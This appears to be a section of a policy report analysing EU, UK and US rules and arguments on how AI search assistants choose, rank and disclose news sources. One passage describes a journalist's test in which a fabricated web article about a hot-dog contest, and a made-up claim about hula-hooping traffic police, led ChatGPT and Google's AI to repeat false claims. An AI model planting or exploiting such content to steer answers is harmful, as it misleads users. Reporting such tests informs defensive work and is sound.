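The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts ChatGPT search far above the threshold, with an average of 185.6 million monthly recipients in the six months to 30 September. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

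The designation matters for source selection because the Commission didn't limit search engines to services that return a list of links. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that retrieves, synthesises and presents information, including information from the web. The duties should therefore apply to an answer about the strike that ChatGPT composes from search results.

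It is less clear whether the DSA's duties cover answers written without a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include when it assesses the risks of its search engine. If regulators reject that argument, an answer about how strike ballots work could be covered only when ChatGPT searches, though the user may hardly notice the difference.

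Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service every year and before it launches features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They include risks to elections and to fundamental rights such as media freedom and pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility. That's a sensible reading, but the article doesn't set a minimum number of outlets or require OpenAI to publish its ranking factors. OpenAI will first judge how serious the risk is, and independent auditors and the Commission will then review that judgement.

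The public might not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until spring 2028, and then with confidential passages removed. Audits are annual, and the DSA lets a company publish its assessment up to three months after it receives the auditors' report. The Commission can ask earlier for an explanation of how the algorithms work, but it doesn't have to publish the reply.

Law firms such as Burges Salmon also list transparency about recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see, among the new obligations. However, Article 27, which requires companies to set out the main parameters of these systems, applies to online platforms, and the DSA treats search engines as a separate category. Article 38 covers very large search engines and requires them to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This option might stop ChatGPT from using saved memories to rewrite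 a query, but it wouldn't reveal why the agency ranked above the weekly.

Access for researchers looks more promising. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks, subject to protection for trade secrets. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. For ChatGPT, researchers could request records of which pages it retrieved and left out, or which engine supplied them, and these would be better evidence than the removed label.

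Researchers who haven't been vetted have a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. This works well for studying a social network, where posts are public, but it's unclear how much the right adds for ChatGPT, because most of its answers are visible only to the person who asked.

The DSA defines an advertisement as information that a service presents in return for payment to promote that information. A publisher's licence doesn't count as advertising, because OpenAI pays the publisher. The risk assessment concerns effects, so if licences made ChatGPT favour a few large publishers, OpenAI would have to consider that regardless of who paid.

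### Ranking parameters and paid placement in EU law

The EU's most direct rule on ranking disclosure is Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020. It requires search engines to describe publicly, in plain language, the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. They don't have to reveal their algorithms.

This law can plausibly apply to composed answers, because it defines a search engine as a service that returns results "in any format", and ranking as the relevance given to results, whatever technology presents them. On that reading, OpenAI's "multiple factors" falls well short of describing the main parameters. But legislators wrote the rule with lists in mind, and its purpose is to protect businesses that offer goods or services through websites, a description that fits a newspaper selling subscriptions better than a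 volunteer's blog.

The regulation also requires a search engine to explain how payment from a website can influence its ranking. Payment can be indirect, for example when a business accepts an extra obligation that in practice raises its rank. An ordinary licence isn't payment of this kind, since the publisher receives the money. A publisher that accepted a lower fee in return for prominence would be much closer to paying for its rank. Such a deal is plausible, since the leaked description of OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program mentioned "priority placement", although OpenAI disputed parts of the report.

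In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, arguing that newer laws largely duplicate it. The regulation remains in force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the repeal. The newer laws don't fully replace it for ChatGPT, because the DSA's rule on disclosing parameters applies only to platforms. Repeal could remove the clearest duty to explain ranking as ChatGPT comes under closer supervision.

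In consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans showing search results without clearly disclosing any advertisements and any payments made specifically to rank products higher. The ban could apply to an answer that recommends products as well as to a list of results, because the directive's definition of ranking doesn't depend on the technology used. It applies poorly to news citations, because an assistant that cites a news source isn't usually ranking products for sale. For the ban to cover a licensing deal, the publisher would also have to provide a payment or concession specifically in return for higher ranking.

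The directive separately requires an explanation of the main parameters for ranking products, but it exempts search engines as defined in the Platform-to-Business Regulation. If legislators repeal the regulation, they will also have to decide what to do with that exemption.

### Competition law and Google's AI answers

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is concerned that Google may not offer publishers appropriate compensation, and that publishers may be unable to refuse this use without losing their place in Google Search. Winsome Marketing, an agency, says nobody has clearly defined "appropriate compensation". Opening the investigation does not mean the Commission has found that Google broke the law.

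This investigation directly concerns how Google makes composed answers. A licence plays a very different role here than under the advertising rules. Paying publishers for a licence would be a possible remedy, and ranking would be a problem for the Commission only if Google then favoured the publishers it paid. Google's opt-out setting addresses at least part of the second concern.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest technology companies, defines ranking in a way that suits AI answers unusually well, because the definition applies even if a service presents only one result. Google may not rank its own services above similar ones from other companies, and it must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. This could matter for the high share of YouTube links in AI Overviews. OpenAI has no such duties unless the Commission also designates ChatGPT under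 this act. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that is no longer far-fetched if ChatGPT meets the thresholds.

### The UK's requirements for Google

British regulation is more specific, but it applies only to Google. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in general search in October 2025. The designation allows the CMA to impose targeted rules, called conduct requirements.

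Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, Google must rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its generative AI features. It must also be transparent about how it ranks and give sufficient notice of changes. The legal text, the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*, names AI Overviews and AI Mode, but it defines the AI features as those offered within general search, which leaves out the separate Gemini chatbot.

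The requirement covers how results are ranked and presented, so it should apply to the choice of links in an overview. It is less clear how far it applies to the overview's sentences. Giving the agency the more prominent link in an overview on the strike, when the facts came from the weekly, seems to be a question of presentation. But a rule about ranking may be of little use if the overview adopts the operator's description of the pay offer and ignores the union's.

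One category of ranking change in the notice includes only changes that "Google can explain". An engineer can explain a decision to give newer pages more weight, but a new language model might shift citations from one group of outlets to another for reasons nobody at Google understands. Such a shift could fall outside this category. The sudden fall in large shopping sites' citations around 31 August, which Liu recorded, is the kind of event that would test this limit if it also occurred in the UK.

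Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* describes the CMA's January proposal, which allowed Google to withhold details that were commercially sensitive or whose release would undermine legitimate aims. Fighting spam is presumably one of those aims, and a fair one, because a precise account of how ranking works would help people who want to manipulate the results. The proposal also required an effective process for complaints about ranking, which may be more useful to a small publisher than a list of ranking factors.

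This rule deals with licences better than the rules on paid placement do, because it doesn't depend on who pays whom. According to the CMA's *Fair ranking CR interpretative notes*, Google should base its decisions on factors that give users the most relevant and high-quality results. If Google promoted the agency's article because it had a contract, or demoted it because each use cost a cent, it would therefore seem to break the rule, though the CMA would have to detect this first.

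The publisher requirement, imposed on 3 June, covers permission and credit. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, and to publish a clear explanation of how it uses that content. Google may not demote a publisher in the rest of Search for opting out. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives the deadline as 3 December 2026, with three more months for a page-level control.

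The page-level control should help with mixed outlets. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* described a setting that included or excluded a whole property, with inclusion as the default. With page-level control, the weekly could withhold its investigations and still let AI Overviews use its timetable notices. The requirement reaches further than the fair ranking rule in one respect, because the CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* also considers services outside search, such as the Gemini assistant.

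The requirement does not create a right to payment, which the law firm Steptoe, in *The Tiger Awakes*, considers a limit on its practical impact. Licensing is outside the rule, so Google can choose whether to pay a publisher for content, provided that it honours a refusal. Steptoe also reports a complaint from the PPA, a trade body for British publishers, that publishers can't make separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

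### American guidance

The United States has no general law that requires an assistant to explain its ranking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. In letters in 2002 and 2013, its staff said that search companies should clearly distinguish paid results, because consumers expect relevance to determine ordinary ones. The 2013 letter extended this principle to new formats, including results read aloud by a voice assistant. The same logic should cover answers that an assistant writes, but the letters are nonbinding guidance.

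The letters deal with payments to the search company, so they don't address a normal publisher licence, in which the company pays the publisher. In a 2023 post, FTC staff advised more broadly that people should know if a chatbot steers them to a website because of a commercial relationship. A licence is a commercial relationship, so a boost for licensees would fall under that advice. But a staff post has little legal force, and in 2025 the FTC removed many posts from that period.

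The ban on deception gives the companies' voluntary statements some legal force. If OpenAI let advertisers influence answers after promising that they couldn't, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. It would have much less basis for a case about publisher licences, because OpenAI has promised little about them.

Federal procurement rules set conditions for the language models that government agencies buy. An executive order of July 2025 requires those models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and guidance from the White House budget office that December explained how agencies should write this into contracts. The rules cover what a model writes, including the answers an assistant composes, but they don't mention the ranking of news outlets or treat licences as payment for ranking. They also don't apply to the version of an assistant that the public uses.

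The order forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Grok 3's instruction in 2025 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation would test this exception. The instruction looks like a partisan judgement about sources, but users could read it by asking Grok, so xAI might have argued that it was readily accessible.

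## Whether developers owe the public an account of their sourcing

A company can comply with every disclosure law that applies to it and still tell readers very little about why its assistant cites one outlet and ignores another. Whether it owes them more depends partly on whether choosing sources is like editing a newspaper. If it is, people might expect the company to stand behind its choices, as they expect a newspaper to. But American law stops the government from telling editors what to print, so the same comparison gives the company a reason to refuse to explain those choices.

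### Editors, advisers and free speech

People were debating what search companies should disclose long before chatbots could search the web. In *Shaping the Web*, Introna and Nissenbaum (2000) argued that search engines systematically exclude certain sites and types of site, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and doubted that the market would correct this. Granka (2010), in *The Politics of Search*, reports that Introna and Nissenbaum wanted public oversight of search engines and full disclosure of how the companies index and rank pages.

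Google later commissioned Volokh and Falk's *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (2012), which treats ranking as a form of editing. The paper compares search results to a newspaper's choice of which agency stories to run and which to put at the top of the front page. Ranking algorithms contain the judgements of the people who write them. When Google's engineers decided to count links from other sites, for example, they were expressing an opinion about what makes a page valuable.

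Volokh and Falk rely on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Two lower courts had already applied similar reasoning to search results. Volokh and Falk conclude that the First Amendment would bar the government from ordering Google to rank more fairly, even if Google put its own services first. Volokh explained in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, a post on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that he wrote the paper "as an advocate, and not as a disinterested academic".

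Granka, who worked at Google as well as Stanford, points out that editors decide case by case, whereas a search engine applies one algorithm to everything. Newsrooms also follow standing rules, which narrows that difference. A bigger problem is that Volokh and Falk's reasoning fits a link-counting formula much better than it fits a language model. An engineer who chooses to count links has an opinion about links, but when a model tends to select Booking.com over Expedia, it's quite possible that nobody at the company thinks Booking.com is the better source or even knows about the pattern.

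The Supreme Court considered a related issue in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts under its own content standards, and that a state can't interfere just to get what it considers a better ideological balance. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. The same doubt applies to assistants. Telling a model to favour original sources, as Claude's leaked search instructions did, is a recognisable editorial choice, but it's harder to find one in a model's unexplained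 tendency to favour a newspaper's name.

Calling source selection "editorial" can also increase a company's responsibility. A newspaper can refuse to print a reply, but it can be sued for libel over what it does print. Under Section 230, an American law, websites generally aren't liable for what their users post. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, argues in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that AI companies could be held responsible for their answers because they are talking to people directly. If a company responds to a regulator's questions about ranking by calling its answers editorial work, it can't easily call a false answer a neutral summary of other people's work. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Slashdot's *First Amendment Protection For Search Results?*, preferred Google's claim to an editor's judgement over what he called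 "the sacred infallibility of robotic sorting".

Developers could be protected against orders about ranking and still be required to disclose some information. The Florida and Texas laws also made companies explain individual decisions to remove posts, and in *Moody* the Court said the test for those rules was whether they unduly burden expression. Later in 2024, a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, since this would force them to take positions on controversial subjects. An American law that made OpenAI list the publishers it pays would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than one that made it explain which outlets it considers trustworthy.

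In *Speech Engines* (2014), the law professor James Grimmelmann compared a search engine to an adviser instead of an editor. People consult an adviser for their own purposes. The adviser can have opinions and needn't treat every website equally, but owes the user loyalty. On this view, a search company does wrong if it presents a ranking as its best advice without believing that it is.

Elgesem (2008), in *Search engines and the public use of reason*, had reached a similar position from Kant's philosophy. Elgesem treats a search result as the search engine's testimony that certain pages are the most relevant. People can rely on testimony and still reason for themselves, but they need some basis for judging it. Elgesem therefore concludes that search companies must publish their policies and keep to them, though they needn't publish the details of their algorithms. Elgesem argues that they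 owe users this even though the service is free and users can switch, because people trust search engines to give them access to the web.

The adviser comparison suits an assistant best. Someone who asks why the trains aren't running wants help with a problem, and probably doesn't care which newspapers the company prefers. The comparison also suggests that the company owes only the facts that would change how much a sensible person relied on the answer.

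### Why readers might need an account

The think tank IPPR makes the broadest case for disclosure in *AI's got news for you* (2026), which describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices". In IPPR's test of 100 news questions, ChatGPT cited The Telegraph in 4% of answers, GB News in 3%, The Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. Someone who read a single answer with a link to The Guardian could not have known how rarely ChatGPT cited these other outlets.

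Einarsson and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in Iceland. Their reviewers could flag a bad source but not a missing one. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster, even though Icelanders rate it as the most politically independent outlet. Nobody could have learned of the omission from a single answer; it took a count across all 287 web answers.

Newspapers also leave things out, and they don't publish lists of the agency stories they rejected. But a rival or critic can buy a copy and see what's missing. An AI search assistant writes each answer for one person and may write a different one a minute later, so only the company that runs it has anything like a full record of its choices. The public's lack of access to that record seems a better argument for disclosure than the omissions themselves.

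Paying some outlets for content gives AI companies a conflict of interest. IPPR complains of "murky rules" under which these companies pay for and prioritise some outlets while using others for free. The evidence that licensing raises an outlet's ranking is weak, but people normally declare conflicts of interest before anyone has proved bias, so that others can check for it.

GoTo, a search engine from the late 1990s, ranked sites by how much they bid. Elgesem sees nothing wrong with this method, provided that users knew about it. But if a company told users that its ordinary results included no paid ones and then mixed some in, it would be deceiving them. By this reasoning, OpenAI could openly give its partners priority, but doing so secretly would be wrong if readers believed that ChatGPT chose sources only for their relevance.

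Search companies already faced a complaint about disclosure when the web had only about two billion pages. *Search engines and editorial integrity* quotes an accusation that they were putting advertisements into results "without clear and conspicuous disclosure". The article supports the complaint but expresses hope that companies will change because their users want it, before the government forces them to.

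Another reason for developers to explain their sourcing is the number of people affected. Roa Powell of IPPR calls AI tools "the front door to news" and objects that a handful of companies control it. Khan and colleagues warn in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that models' preferences among sources could shape what people see on a large scale. They want more transparency from developers, better tools for auditing models, and ways for users to override a model's preferences. Competition may not solve the problem, since the models with strong preferences mostly prefer the same outlets. Switching models does sometimes change what readers see. A British reader who moves from ChatGPT to AI Overviews will see much more of the BBC, but few readers would know that beforehand.

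In a campaign that began in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and its partners made the narrower demand that the original news source behind AI-generated material be apparent and accessible to the public. This would help a broadcaster whose reporting an assistant uses without credit, but it wouldn't show which broadcasters the assistant never uses.

A publicly funded service probably owes the public a fuller account of its sourcing than a private one does. Einarsson and colleagues argue that someone who asks a public institution about a contested political question relies on it to vouch for both its facts and its sources. They advise public bodies that buy an AI service to ask how accurate its answers are, where they come from, and how anyone checks their sourcing.

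### Whether disclosure would help manipulators

The most common objection to disclosure is that people would use the information to manipulate search results. Elgesem quotes Witten, Gori and Numerico, who believe that users have a right to know how a search engine selects information, but that spam would increase "without bound" if companies published the details. Granka makes the same objection and adds that spammers would gain more from full transparency than searchers would.

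Early in 2026, Germain showed that manipulating AI search takes little inside knowledge. He published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim to people who asked. He also made up traffic police famous for hula-hooping. During the Scientific American interview, the presenter searched for them and got an AI Overview that described two of them by name.

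Germain's test is striking, but he picked an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic, so he had almost no competition in a data void he had created himself. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take his title with a rival article and failed. Germain thinks she failed mainly because his BBC report and several blog posts had already repeated his claim, even though the BBC report said it was false.

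Germain's test undermines the idea that secrecy protects assistants, because he succeeded without knowing any ranking formula. Companies do the same thing for money. Germain cites a study of questions about the best product of some kind, in which about 44% of the time ChatGPT cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first. But the test also shows that assistants can be easy to fool, which is a reason to be careful about giving manipulators more help.

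The risk of disclosing a fact about sourcing depends on whether a dishonest site could exploit it. If OpenAI announced that ChatGPT favours pages less than 30 days old, such a site could easily change its dates. A label on links to Le Monde showing that OpenAI pays the newspaper would give a dishonest site nothing to use. Companies can also publish a rule without revealing how they enforce it. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced.

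### Trade secrets and changing settings

Granka also argues that secrecy helps competition. If companies published their algorithms, rivals could copy the best one, and every search engine might return the same results. Searchers would then have less choice, and a site that ranked badly on one search engine would rank badly on all.

That's a reasonable argument against publishing a whole ranking system, but it doesn't apply to a list of paid partners or a count of citations. Rivals can already see whom an assistant cites by asking it questions, and monitoring firms do this on an enormous scale. For more sensitive material, such as records of rejected pages, a company could give access to researchers who agree to keep it confidential.

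Licensing terms are harder to disclose because publishers, like developers, want to keep them private. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, finds the secrecy understandable but says it stops publishers from establishing a baseline for fair payment. A label could show that a payment exists while keeping the amount private.

AI companies can also say, with some justification, that their settings change too often to describe. ChatGPT's modes, suppliers and query format all changed during the summer of 2026, so a detailed description from July would have misled readers by September. But general rules can last while details change, just as a newspaper can keep the same rules on anonymous sources for years while printing a new front page every day. A company could describe the rules it intends to keep, such as whether it honours publishers' blocks,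 and announce large changes with a date.

A more serious limit is that some effects, apparently including RÚV's absence in Iceland, don't come from any rule. Even an honest description of the rules would leave them out, so someone has to count the citations to find them.

### What readers do with sources

Granka expected few searchers to seek out details about ranking. Surveys suggest that many people don't open the links they already have. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of respondents said they consistently click through from AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 8% of South Koreans and 1% of people in the UK said they always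 or often go from a chatbot to the original news source, but those figures include everyone who never gets news from a chatbot.

Even the higher figures are self-reported. The tracking data on American desktop users suggests much less clicking, with about one ChatGPT session in twenty leading to an outside site, though a person who clicks regularly can still have many sessions without a click. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen ran a field experiment with more than 1,000 users and found that AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by about 39.8% without making people more satisfied with their searches. People may therefore stop at the summary even when it serves them no better than the ordinary results would.

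Fewer clicks may also make it harder for search companies to notice when they have chosen a bad source. Granka describes clicks as a kind of vote, because search engines can promote the results that people open most. If most people read an answer about the rail strike and leave without opening a source, the company learns little about whether the regional weekly's report would have been more useful than the agency's.

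People who do click through to sources seem to be the ones who would use better information. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they click through to verify the news or learn more about the source. They were less likely to say they click through for more detail (51%, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media).

The sources an AI answer cites can influence people who never click on them. Reeves describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. More than 90% of people who completely trusted a cited source trusted the answer, compared with around 25% of those who neither trusted nor distrusted the source and around 10% of those who completely distrusted it. This finding helps publishers argue that AI companies need their brands, and a correlation can't show that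 the brand caused the trust. But *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that people trusted an answer significantly more when it had citations.

If a newspaper's name makes an answer more believable, readers have an interest in knowing how the name got there. A label beside the link would tell them without a click, which is the best reply to the claim that nobody would use disclosures. The label could also backfire, because readers might take "paid partner" as a warning about the newspaper or as a sign of quality. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the remedies they argue for, and suggest studying how labels and source controls affect what users trust and check.

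Other kinds of disclosure don't need a large audience. Few people would read a table of ChatGPT's hundred most-cited outlets, but the editor of the regional weekly, media reporters and anyone planning an audit would.

### Information without power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that transparency alone doesn't lead to accountability. Someone who learns about a problem may have no power to fix it. A company can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. People can also look inside a system without understanding it, particularly one that keeps changing.

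Their criticism applies well to assistants. A company could publish its whole system prompt and a thousand pages of ranking documents, and the weekly's editor would still not know why ChatGPT leaves the paper out. Even if the editor found out, there might be nobody to complain to. In Iceland, the people who discovered RÚV's absence included members of the university that runs the service, and they discovered it before the launch, so they could do something about it. Disclosure is more useful when it goes to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator who handles complaints or a public body that can refuse to renew a contract.

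But government officials could abuse power over an assistant's sources. In 2018 President Trump complained that 96% of Google's results for "Trump News" came from "National Left-Wing Media", asked whether this was illegal, and said that it would be addressed. When a reporter asked Trump's economic adviser Larry Kudlow whether the administration wanted to regulate Google, he replied, "We're taking a look at it," according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Brendan Carr's 2024 letter to technology companies about their use of NewsGuard also put official pressure on them over news sources.

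Trump didn't need disclosure from Google to make his complaint, so keeping sourcing secret wouldn't prevent this kind of pressure. But official figures could make the pressure more effective, especially if they sorted outlets into left and right. An audit that reports citations by outlet and leaves readers to draw political conclusions would be safer, as would one run by a body that doesn't answer to ministers. The law should also require only disclosure. Volokh and Falk warn that a government that can control how Google orders ordinary results would logically have the same power over results about politics. This is a good reason not to let ministers set quotas for outlets, but a much weaker objection to making a company disclose whom it pays.

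### What each remedy would reveal

The main proposals differ in what they would reveal and who would learn it.

| Remedy | What it would reveal | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Published sourcing policy | The rules a company means to follow | Everyone |
| Labels for paid partners | Which cited outlets the company pays | People reading the answer |
| "Nutrition labels" | Where an answer came from and what shaped it | People reading the answer |
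| Access to logs | Which pages the assistant retrieved, opened and left out | Approved researchers |
| Regular independent audits | How often the assistant cites each outlet, and how this changes | Everyone |
| Source controls | How an answer changes when the user picks the outlets | The user who tries them |

IPPR has proposed standard "nutrition labels" for AI news, but its announcement doesn't specify what they would list. Einarsson and colleagues mention a related technology called Content Credentials, which attaches information about a file's origin to the file. This could help show that a photograph or an article came from a particular newsroom, but it wouldn't explain why an assistant chose that newsroom.

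Unlike the other proposals, source controls give the user power as well as information. Khan and colleagues favour controls that let people adjust a model's preferences to match their own judgement. The risk is that people will pick only outlets they agree with, but they can already do that with newspapers.

### An assistant that never cites the main broadcaster

In two tests, an assistant never cited the country's main broadcaster, probably for very different reasons. ChatGPT did not cite the BBC in IPPR's test, but the BBC had tried to block AI companies, and IPPR thinks OpenAI was respecting its wishes. In the Icelandic test, RÚV turned up regularly when the researchers reran their questions with a different output format.

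An independent audit would be the first step, because someone has to establish that the broadcaster really is missing. If an assistant cites an outlet in a proportion p of its answers, the chance that it never does so in n independent answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant cites a broadcaster in a share p of its answers, the chance of finding no citations in n answers falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. No citations in 100 answers, as IPPR found for the BBC, therefore suggests a true rate below about 3% for questions of that kind. No citations in 287 answers, as in Iceland, suggests a rate below about 1%. Auditors could also repeat the same questions every month to find out when a broadcaster disappeared from the answers. The disappearance might coincide with a crawler block or a new model, but an audit alone wouldn't show the cause.

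A published policy would probably be enough to explain the BBC's absence. If OpenAI stated that ChatGPT doesn't cite publishers that block its search crawler, anyone could check the BBC's robots.txt file and see why the BBC is missing. But such a policy would have been misleading in Iceland. The service's prompt told the model to prefer reputable sources and avoid partisan ones, so a reader would have expected it to favor RÚV.

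Labels for paid partners would do little in either case, because a missing broadcaster has no link to label. On ChatGPT, readers would see that OpenAI pays The Guardian and might suspect, perhaps wrongly, that this is why the BBC is missing. A nutrition label could be more useful if it covered the assistant as well as the answer. British readers need to know that the assistant can't use BBC journalism because the BBC blocks it, and the label could include this in one line.

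Logs would be the best way to find a cause inside the system. If the broadcaster's pages never appear among the search results, the cause is probably a block, the index or the wording of the queries. If they appear but the model drops them, researchers should look at the ranking and how the model chooses sources. Logs of real conversations contain private questions, but a company could instead let researchers submit their own questions and see the full record of each search. Researchers would also need to rerun the questions, changing one setting at a time, which the Icelandic comparison didn't do.

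With source controls, a reader could ask the assistant for the broadcaster's reports. If they appear, they were available and the assistant had been passing them over; if none appear, a block is more likely. This test is crude, but anyone can do it for a broadcaster they know.

Finding the cause could also shift some responsibility away from the developer. If the BBC's own block keeps it out of ChatGPT, licence fee payers might reasonably ask the BBC why the journalism they fund is missing from a tool many of them use. The BBC could answer that it shouldn't have to give its work to OpenAI for free. IPPR's proposals try to address both concerns by making AI companies pay for news and using public money for an AI news service led by the BBC.
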